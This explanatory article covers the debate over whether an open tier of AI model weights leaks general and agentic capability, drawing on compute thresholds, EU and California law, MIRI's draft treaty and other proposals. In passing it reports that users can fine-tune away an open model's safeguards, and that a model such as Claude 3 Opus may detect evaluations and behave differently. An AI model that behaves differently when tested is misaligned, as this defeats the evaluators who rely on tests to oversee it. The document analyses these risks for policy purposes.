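# The objection that any open tier of AI models leaks general and agentic capability

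## Open and closed tiers, and the claim that the open one leaks

An AI language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, or publish the file. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements in between: a chat application, a programming interface, and an interface through which customers can also adjust the model. A few developers also publish their training data and code, but most do not, so "open-weight" fits models such as Meta's Llama better than "open source".

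Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and publishing it gives everyone the finished model. Researchers can study its internal workings, a clinic can run it without sending patient notes to another company, and speakers of a minority language can adapt it. The same access lets a user remove the safeguards, by retraining the model until it stops refusing harmful requests or by deleting the filtering code around it.

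An open release also cannot be undone. A hosting site such as Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues note deters many casual users. But copies remain on private disks, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once or cut off a customer, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Any check on an open model therefore has to happen before release and allow for what other people will do to the model later, perhaps with methods that do not exist yet.

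A two-tier rule is meant to keep most of the benefits while limiting that exposure. A regulator, or the developer under a regulator's supervision, sorts each model before release. Developers may publish models in the open tier, but they must keep models in the closed tier under their own control and secure the weights against theft. The sorting can be based on size, scores on tests for dangerous abilities, or breadth. A narrow model is built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. A general-purpose model can do many kinds, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. In the usual proposal, small or narrow models go in the open tier and large general ones in the closed tier.

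### Training, agents and compute

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. The first is pre-training, a large run on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of broad data, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Post-training covers everything after that, including fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data or tasks, and distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

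It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The scores can come from a reward model, which is a second model that rates the first one's outputs, or from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether an answer or a completed task is correct, for instance by running the code. Some developers ask a general language model, called an AI judge, to grade or compare the outputs.

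Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general-purpose models come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, or pre-training, though larger pre-training runs continue to help. This matters for any open tier because someone who downloads a model does not have to pay for its pre-training. Much of the later training now aims to produce agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results.

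The standard measure of a model's size, for legal purposes, is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb gives the figure for pre-training:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in use, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly 4 more. N counts only the parameters in use because many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token.

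Take 20 billion parameters and about 8.3 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{24}$$

Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same text takes 10^25 FLOP, and increasing the parameters tenfold again takes 10^26. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules provides a rough check. It gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset. Under the formula, that corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens, which is a large dataset.

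The 6ND rule of thumb omits the compute a model needs in reinforcement learning to generate the attempts it learns from, which is about 2N operations per token. It also omits the compute a model uses when answering, which developers now rely on heavily to get better results on hard problems. Most importantly, compute is only a proxy for ability. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. As long as it continues, 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a better model each year.

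### Where lawmakers have drawn lines

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones and carries "systemic risk". A developer can contest this by arguing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, and it must adjust the threshold when changes in technology require it. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

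A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, the appointment of an EU representative. Neither exemption applies once the model counts as a systemic risk. Even then, the Act has no general ban on publishing the weights, although a duty to protect a model from theft and misuse is hard to reconcile with a public download.

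Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A market restriction could stop a company from offering an open model in Europe, but it would not delete copies that people already had.

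Most people who modify someone else's model don't take on a developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines impose those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 10^24 FLOP model worked out above, that is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The resulting obligations are paperwork: a transparency report and, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a published safety framework and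 summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The framework must describe how the company secures *unreleased* weights, so that provision doesn't cover weights that are already public.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) describe SB 53's aim as generating evidence for later policy, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found no substantive standard in the state's law that a frontier model must meet before release. That may change. A day later, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations, which are not yet law, for state-set standards, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. A shutdown order would work poorly on a model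 that thousands of people have downloaded, though it would work well on one that runs on its developer's servers.

The United States came closest to controlling weights themselves with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, those above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule exempted open weights from the start. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, even above 10^26 FLOP, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

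This rule has not quite been rescinded, though people often describe it that way. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so in practice it restrains nobody. But the law firm Pillsbury, writing after a later ruling by the Government Accountability Office, treated the rule as still having some legal effect until it is formally rescinded. A voluntary federal review scheme followed in August 2026, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the scheme leaves out open-weight models too.

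So none of these lines separates models developers may publish from models they may not. The two-tier rule is still a proposal, and some of the proposed lines, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, are well below any now in law.

### The objection in numbered form

The leakage objection is the claim that what the open tier releases lets others rebuild, over time, what the closed tier withholds. Its parts are these:

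1. Others can extend a released model cheaply. Whoever downloads it starts from the product of the expensive pre-training run and pays only for the post-training that adds what was missing, such as the ability to work as an agent.
2. The compute that a given capability needs keeps falling, so models that fit under a fixed threshold come to do what only larger ones once could.
3. Training tools spread with the models. An open tier keeps up a public stock of training code, datasets, reward models and verifiers, along with people who know how to use them, and little of this works only on small models.
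4. Release is permanent. If somebody finds a better way to draw ability out of existing models, it applies to every suitable model already published.
5. So the gap between the tiers closes, or it stops mattering.

If the argument's premises are all true, the best system anyone can build from open parts never gets worse and probably keeps improving. But the conclusion that the gap between open and closed systems closes does not follow, because closed developers can use the same algorithms and tools, usually with far more compute. For the gap to close, the open side has to improve faster than the closed side.

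The objection holds only if open release itself makes a difference, either by speeding up the fall in the compute needed for a given capability or by saving people the cost of pre-training. Researchers also publish methods in papers, and engineers carry them from one employer to the next. If the compute needed would fall just as quickly without open weights, then the compute threshold has a problem that closing the open tier would not fix.

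How much of this a critic has to prove depends on the version of the objection. The weak version is that a threshold fixed at some number of FLOP fails with time. To support it, a critic has to show little more than that compute requirements are falling and that a release is permanent. Lawmakers have already partly conceded this version, since the Commission must adjust its threshold when necessary and SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions from January 2027.

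The strong version of the objection is that no general-purpose model can safely be open, whatever its size. Taken literally, this includes GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, though it is hard to see how anyone could turn GPT-2 into a dangerous agent without in effect training a new model. A defender can answer that old weights were never the main worry, and that a lawful open tier sustains the tools and the skilled people. This reply is coherent, but it turns the objection into a case against much of open AI research, which is much more to prohibit than a set of model weights.

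### Catching up, and becoming dangerous while behind

"Closes, or stops mattering" covers a relative harm and an absolute one. The relative harm is that the open tier catches up with the closed tier, and the closed developers or their governments lose whatever advantage they held. The absolute harm is that the open tier becomes capable enough to do serious damage, no matter how far ahead the closed tier is by then.

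Frontier lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in the best open-weight one. It doesn't measure how much harm open models can do in absolute terms. Suppose the lag is constant at L, and closed models become able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon at time T. Open models can do the same at T + L, even though the lag has not shrunk. The lag leaves a period of length L, which Bengio and colleagues put at under a year, to prepare defences. Conversely, open models could catch up with closed ones while neither can do much damage.

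Policy documents already contain both ideas, usually without separating them. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature says that the law targets the most advanced systems, but that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation. In 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government track both specific indicators of risk and the gap in capability between open and proprietary models. Model size is a particularly poor guide to absolute harm. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* notes that people generate child abuse imagery with open models well below the ten-billion-parameter threshold for the agency's "dual-use" category.

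How to repair a failing threshold depends on this distinction. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) compared fixed compute thresholds with thresholds that move with the largest training run. About 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and they forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The moving threshold is clearly better for a regulator worried about its workload or about keeping the closed tier to a handful of leading systems.

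A line set relative to the largest training run is worse than a fixed line for limiting absolute danger. Kumar and Manning estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year. At that pace, a line kept at a tenth of the largest run rises tenfold every 17 to 20 months, and the open tier rises with it. A fixed line holds compute constant, but better algorithms raise what that compute can do, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the line to hold the open tier's *capability* constant.

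Judging each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can each look acceptable and still add up to a large one. Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a regulator could approve every release and end up with an open tier it would have refused at the start.

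## The case against any open tier for general-purpose models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on how to avoid losing control of AI systems smarter than people, has argued longer than most for keeping powerful models closed. In early 2024, it submitted a public comment for the NTIA's report on open weights (MIRI, 2024). It thought the models of the day were probably safe because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Before that changed, it wanted to establish a precedent that developers should publish weights only when they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

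### What a test can't settle

MIRI's argument starts with how hard it is to know what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards is much better at showing that it has an ability than that it lacks one. A better prompt may bring out an ability the tester missed, and so may fine-tuning or scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in stages. Thousands of people keep experimenting with an open model after its release, when nobody can withdraw it.

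Fine-tuning is a problem even for a perfect test. Suppose researchers could inspect a model's internal workings and prove that it contains no mechanism for finding security holes in software, which MIRI considered infeasible in 2024. The proof would cover only the weights they inspected, and anyone who downloads the model can train the missing ability into it for a fraction of the original training cost. This is probably the strongest step in the submission's argument, because better testing doesn't weaken it.

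Meta's Llama 3 405B is a good example of a model that could gain an ability after release. Meta published it in July 2024, before anyone had an open recipe for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In February 2025 researchers released s1, a set of about a thousand worked examples. According to *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control*, fine-tuning on those examples was enough to turn Llama 3 405B into a reasoning model very cheaply. A tester in July 2024 could not have measured this ability because the method didn't exist. The paper concludes that one should judge what a release spreads by the compute that went into the model and how well it predicts text, and give little weight to the abilities anyone can draw out at the time of release. This is one reason people who want restrictions keep returning to compute, even though it is a crude measure.

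MIRI also said that if a developer publishes training data and code along with the weights, foreign militaries and oppressive regimes get a stronger model to build on and learn more efficient ways to train the next one.

MIRI did describe a test for deliberate misuse that an open model could pass. A human evaluator, using every feasible enhancement, tries to get the model's help with a task such as developing a biological weapon. If the evaluator fails, and has good reason to think they drew out everything the model can do, the model "may be considered safe". MIRI thought it was harder to test for harm from a model acting on its own, because the model may detect the test and behave differently. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had just shown an early sign of this.

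Open access lets many more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, and MIRI counted this in favour of opening the models of 2024. For stronger models, it proposed that the government fund limited access to their internals. It also saw promise in "self-destructing" models, which developers train to resist fine-tuning on specified tasks. If developers could make this work without listing the dangerous tasks in advance, a model that started out harmless might be safe to publish.

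### An agreement about training

Twenty months later MIRI had moved from release to training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the draft would hold it off for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. The main rules are these:

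1. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
2. Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. This covers every model that predates the agreement.
3. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must first hand over the code, the data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present, must both approve it in writing, and the overseers can ask for copies of the model during training or pause the run.
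4. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list.
5. Within 120 days, governments must find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) and bring it into a registered, monitored facility.
6. Governments must restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

The 10^24 FLOP limit is low. Training at that scale cost around a million dollars in 2025, and two open models of that year were already above it: DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is not enough. It also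 expected any such treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, during which better algorithms would make a 10^24 model stronger. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver should brake, and so places the limit well below the existing frontier.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same compute limits as the version by Scher and colleagues but quite different political arrangements. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Under this draft, a council of fifteen states oversees the treaty, and a training run may go ahead if the new agency doesn't answer the request or ask for more time within 30 days. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, a request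 is refused if either the United States or China doesn't respond. This difference could matter more than the compute thresholds to a university that wants to train a modest open model.

### Sixteen chips, a week and two years

The figure of 16 H100s comes from a calculation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many with 8-bit ones, which are less precise but often good enough for training. Real training runs waste a good part of that. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half the theoretical speed, so each chip does about 990 trillion useful operations a second, and sixteen of them do 1.58 × 10^16. Reaching the monitoring line then takes

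$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 7.3\ \text{days}$$

Reaching the threshold for the outright ban, which takes a hundred times as much compute, would take 730 days. With 16-bit numbers and the same inefficiency, reaching either threshold would take twice as long. So someone with an unregistered cluster can easily cross the lower threshold, but would have to run the machines continuously and undetected for two years to cross the upper one.

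The limit on further training is weaker. By the same calculation, someone improving an existing open model could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days with about $500,000 worth of chips (at 2025 prices). Training beyond the first week would be illegal without approval, but the authorities would have to detect it. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI says clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. The book had called a limit half that size clearly safe.

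How much can someone do without asking anybody? By the 6ND rule, 10^22 FLOP will train a model with 20 billion parameters on

$$\frac{10^{22}}{6 \times (2 \times 10^{10})} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{10}\ \text{tokens}$$

That is 83 billion tokens, a great deal of fine-tuning. The reasoning upgrade to Llama 3 405B would need far less. If each of the thousand examples ran to 10,000 tokens, and the trainer went through the set five times, the bill would be

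$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about an eightieth of the amount that triggers monitoring. The token counts are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of fifty and the conclusion would survive. The kind of late discovery that MIRI warned about in 2024 fits comfortably under the lowest line in its 2025 agreement. The compute limits do stop someone from putting a new pre-training run's worth of work into an old model. They don't stop a cheap trick, so the agreement has to keep people from finding and sharing cheap tricks in the first place.

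### Why the plan needs limits on research

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for doing it anyway. The first is catch-up algorithmic progress, which they assume cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, and 0.6 after three. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers in roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

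Their second reason is that progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. That gain would take close to two years at the average rate, and it came with little warning. The third reason is that some approach other than today's neural networks might need far less hardware, in which case counting chips would achieve very little.

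Under these restrictions, an international office would sort sensitive AI topics into "controlled" research, which it monitors, and "banned" research, which nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. The ban would cover improvements to pre-training, post-training and how models work when answering, as well as better AI chips and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

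To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and reward whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which makes the task look manageable, but some 70,000 people attend the main conferences. They also concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. As a precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. They also cite the American export controls that treated encryption as a munition until 1996, but this precedent is less encouraging for them because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

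Because the agreement restricts research, it can allow a fairly generous lower tier. People may keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those are open, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent their use. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology can get exemptions, in some cases above 10^24 FLOP. The outline of all fifteen articles in MIRI's *Summary* contains no rule about publishing weights, so as far as these rules go, a laboratory could publish the weights of an approved model trained below the limit.

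So even the strictest detailed plan, MIRI's, keeps something like an open tier, frozen at roughly the level of 2025. The plan implies that small open models are tolerable if algorithms stop improving, and that a compute limit will fail if algorithms keep improving, whether or not anyone publishes weights. A government that restricted research and left the open tier alone would therefore address much of the leakage objection, but it would not stop people from applying known methods to models already released.

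Open releases directly threaten the agreement because it controls the training of models but leaves people free to run old ones. Scher and colleagues justified this by saying that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence just by being run, for example by doing AI research. Once a model can do that, they write, governments must control its use as well. Governments could do this with a closed model, but not once thousands of people have copies on private machines. Each stronger open model released before the agreement therefore makes it harder to enforce, which is a better argument for restricting open releases now than any based on the agreement's compute limits.

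### Where other plans draw the line

Scher and colleagues place their draft among several plans to prevent superintelligence until people are ready for it, including Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The plans set very different compute thresholds for regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the lowest would cover a model with a billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens, and the highest would have left most of the open models available in 2025 unregulated.

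Aguirre has written most directly about open release. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), he argues that once artificial general intelligence was widely available, any guardrails on it would be effectively gone, whether its developer or a thief had published it. He uses the term for autonomous systems that do most tasks as well as a human expert. He had in mind Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta would build and open-source such a system, and people at DeepSeek announced a similar aim a year later.

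Aguirre's plan nevertheless sets a higher ceiling on training than MIRI's, at 10^27 FLOP, and separately caps how fast a model may run. Below the training ceiling, he sorts models by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Models that are weak in all three face no requirements, while those that are strong in all three need, among other things, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low) and a kill switch that nobody can remove. People who hold a model's weights can remove almost anything, so the kill switch requirement would rule out an open release, although it doesn't mention one. Aguirre also says that open-weight models should get no exemption from safety rules, and that regulators should assume users will strip out any guardrail they can.

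Two of Aguirre's definitions answer the leakage objection better than a compute limit alone does. He counts a model as autonomous if someone can *easily make* it carry out long tasks, even if its developer released it as a chatbot. Many current open models would qualify by that test. He also adds up compute along the whole chain, so a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute of the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes its teacher's. Shrinking a powerful model therefore wouldn't bring it under the limit. MIRI's draft sets its limit per training run, and its definition of a run doesn't make clear whether ten consecutive runs on the same model count as one. Aguirre's method needs honest records, though, and an anonymous person fine-tuning a downloaded model has no reason to keep any.

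He also doubts that the categories will stay separate. He writes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. If he is right, an open model released as "general but passive" may not stay passive, and a tier that depends on it staying passive will leak agentic capability.

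The remaining plans deal less with weights themselves. Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) for the campaign group ControlAI as a plan to hold off the danger of extinction for at least 20 years. It relies on national regulators, licences and a valid safety case before any deployment. The developer of an open model would also have to make that case for every later modification, which looks nearly impossible if the model is powerful.

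PauseAI, a grassroots campaign, wants a treaty and an international safety agency. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its proposed rules would cover models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and models that developers expect to surpass GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. PauseAI admits that the second criterion may be hard to enforce. Developers could continue only if their models passed tests for dangerous abilities.

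Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty would likewise set a compute threshold. Government safety institutes would oversee audits of models above the threshold and of their developers' governance and information security, and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. One reason the review gives for such security rules is that attackers who obtain the weights might remove the safety filters and fine-tune the model. These rules, like the EU's duty to keep models secure, are hard to reconcile with publishing the weights.

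Gladstone AI, an American company that wrote an action plan for the US State Department in 2024, was the most explicit about publication. It recommended that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. It also proposed licensing based on compute, but one of the plan's authors later stressed that its numbers were only examples and that the regulator should have wide freedom to set the real ones.

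| Proposal | Main line | Effect on open release |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training banned above 10^24 FLOP, monitored from 10^22 | By implication: nobody could train the larger models, and existing ones stay in use |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences, and a safety case before deployment | By implication |
| Aguirre's plan | Training banned above 10^27 FLOP, with graded rules below | By implication in the top grade, and no exemption for open weights |
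| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, or expected to surpass GPT-4 | By implication above the line |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A compute threshold for audits and possible pauses | By implication above the line |
| Gladstone AI's action plan | Licensing levels for a regulator to set | Explicitly, for powerful models |

None of the six bars the release of every general-purpose model. People argue fairly often that no open tier is safe, but when they write rules, they allow small or weak models and mostly regulate the training of large ones.

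### From doubt to prohibition

That pattern suggests what is wrong with the simplest form of MIRI's 2024 argument, which is that nobody should release a model because release is permanent and nobody can rule out that the model has, or will acquire, a dangerous ability. Taken at face value, this is the strong version of the leakage objection, which rules out releasing even GPT-2, and MIRI plainly doesn't hold it. MIRI considered the models of 2024 safe because they were too weak, and its agreement lets anyone train models with up to 10^22 FLOP because such models have so far appeared innocuous. In both cases it treats weakness as good evidence that a danger is absent. The argument needs a further premise about how large the remaining chance of harm is and how large a chance is acceptable.

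One can write down what permanence adds. Let *p* be the chance that a released model later leads to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, *H* the cost of that disaster, *q* the chance that waiting a year would reveal the danger, and *b* the benefit lost by waiting. Then waiting is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times H > b$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay costs $1 billion, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and waiting has an even chance of exposing the problem. Then a *p* of 0.02% is enough to justify the delay. If *H* is human extinction, the required *p* is even smaller. This is a point in MIRI's favour, and people who reply that nobody has shown a given model to be dangerous have missed it. When the harm is large and nobody can undo the release, a developer shouldn't need proof of danger before holding back.

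But *p* counts only marginal risk, so it is small if an equally capable model is already public. *q* must also be above zero. Waiting helps because researchers can test new methods on the withheld model. A seven-month delay would have revealed that Llama 3 405B could learn to reason. But if some unknown method might always turn up later, no amount of waiting will settle the question, and the temporary caution becomes a permanent ban. The question is then whether the total benefit of releasing the model exceeds *p* × *H*, and knowing that nobody can rule out a danger is very little help in estimating either.

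Developers of closed models can't rule out dangerous abilities either, and weights sometimes leak. MIRI's submission listed leaks of Meta's first LLaMA model and a model from the French company Mistral. Closed developers can at least monitor how people use a model and switch it off, which helps a good deal against a terrorist but much less against a system that its makers can't control. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, arguing that nobody knows how to align AI, so hobbyists wouldn't be undoing a solution that the large companies already had. If the companies did solve alignment, he adds, their lead of about six months would give the world time to prepare. He finds human misuse more troubling. Scher and colleagues would answer that six months is useful only where a defence exists, and that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones,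 may stay much cheaper than the defence against them.

MIRI deserves credit for applying its reasoning consistently. If a model might escape anyone's control, the time to intervene is before it is trained, as the 2025 agreement does. Someone who accepts this doubt about control as a reason to close weights, but is content to let companies keep training ever larger closed models, needs a separate argument for trusting those companies with them.

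*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a softer rule that keeps MIRI's burden of proof. It objects to treating openness as a goal in itself and would let developers release models in tiers, according to demonstrated safety and the risk in context. How far this differs from a ban depends on what counts as demonstrated safety. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so if a regulator required certainty, no model would qualify for a tier above the lowest.

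An open tier needn't require certainty about every model. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model failing a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is far from helping an amateur make a weapon. A model that fails badly, even with skilled people trying to help it pass, has a margin of safety. MIRI established that this margin has to cover everything other people will later do to the model. A model already close to a dangerous ability has hardly any margin, so MIRI's conclusion holds for it. Whether a model far below that ability has enough margin depends on how much fine-tuning, distillation and better methods can add to a fixed set of weights.

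## The case that an open tier can be kept

Most people who defend an open tier accept MIRI's point that nobody can recall a published model or foresee everything others will do to it. But they think that some models are far enough from anything dangerous that they can still be published, and that governments have better tools for the rest than a ban on open weights.

The argument became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. Much of the American industry signed a letter in protest.

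The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is more cautious than the case made for open models two years earlier. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* recounts that when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it presented open frontier models as a competitive answer to closed ones. The letter's signatories still argue that open weights increase competition, let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. But they also concede "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They name no capability at which a developer should stop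 publishing weights, so they argue for openness in general rather than for a two-tier rule. They also ask the government to invest in shared datasets, training tools and evaluation frameworks, which are much the same public resources that the leakage objection counts against an open tier.

### Testing open and closed models alike

Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, did not sign. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them.

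Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Open weights matter little to this fear, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it to its army. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, and concedes that open models may be riskier in these areas. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

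Amodei would restrict chips and distillation instead. He argues that China can't train stronger models than the United States without American chips. A crackdown on industrial-scale distillation from American models would stop Chinese companies from making up part of the shortfall. He thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Finally, he would require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities.

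The tests would create an open tier, and Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that does badly on them. A company that finds its closed model can help with a cyberattack can add filters, watch for suspicious customers and release it anyway. But users can strip the filters from an open model, so its developer has to show that the model lacks the ability. A test that treats open and closed models alike would therefore rightly stop more open ones.

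MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that a model that fails the test should be banned. He thinks the ban could be enforced, contrary to the usual objection, because people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, though it would not eliminate it. This argument is plausible for a model that needs a rack of expensive chips but much less so for one that fits on a laptop, although a model that small is also less likely to fail the test.

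American policy is currently some way from this. MacCarthy notes that the government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open models altogether. In an August post on X, Amodei supported the reported plan, which he described as testing open models once they get closer to the frontier. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published the framework by September, so the public can't check which account is right.

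Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its own business. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, complained that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. He has a point about distillation, since Amodei himself says distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would allow, and many of those models are open. The charge is weaker on testing, because Amodei said in his August post that Anthropic had argued for lighter tests on models behind the frontier, which would favour its challengers.

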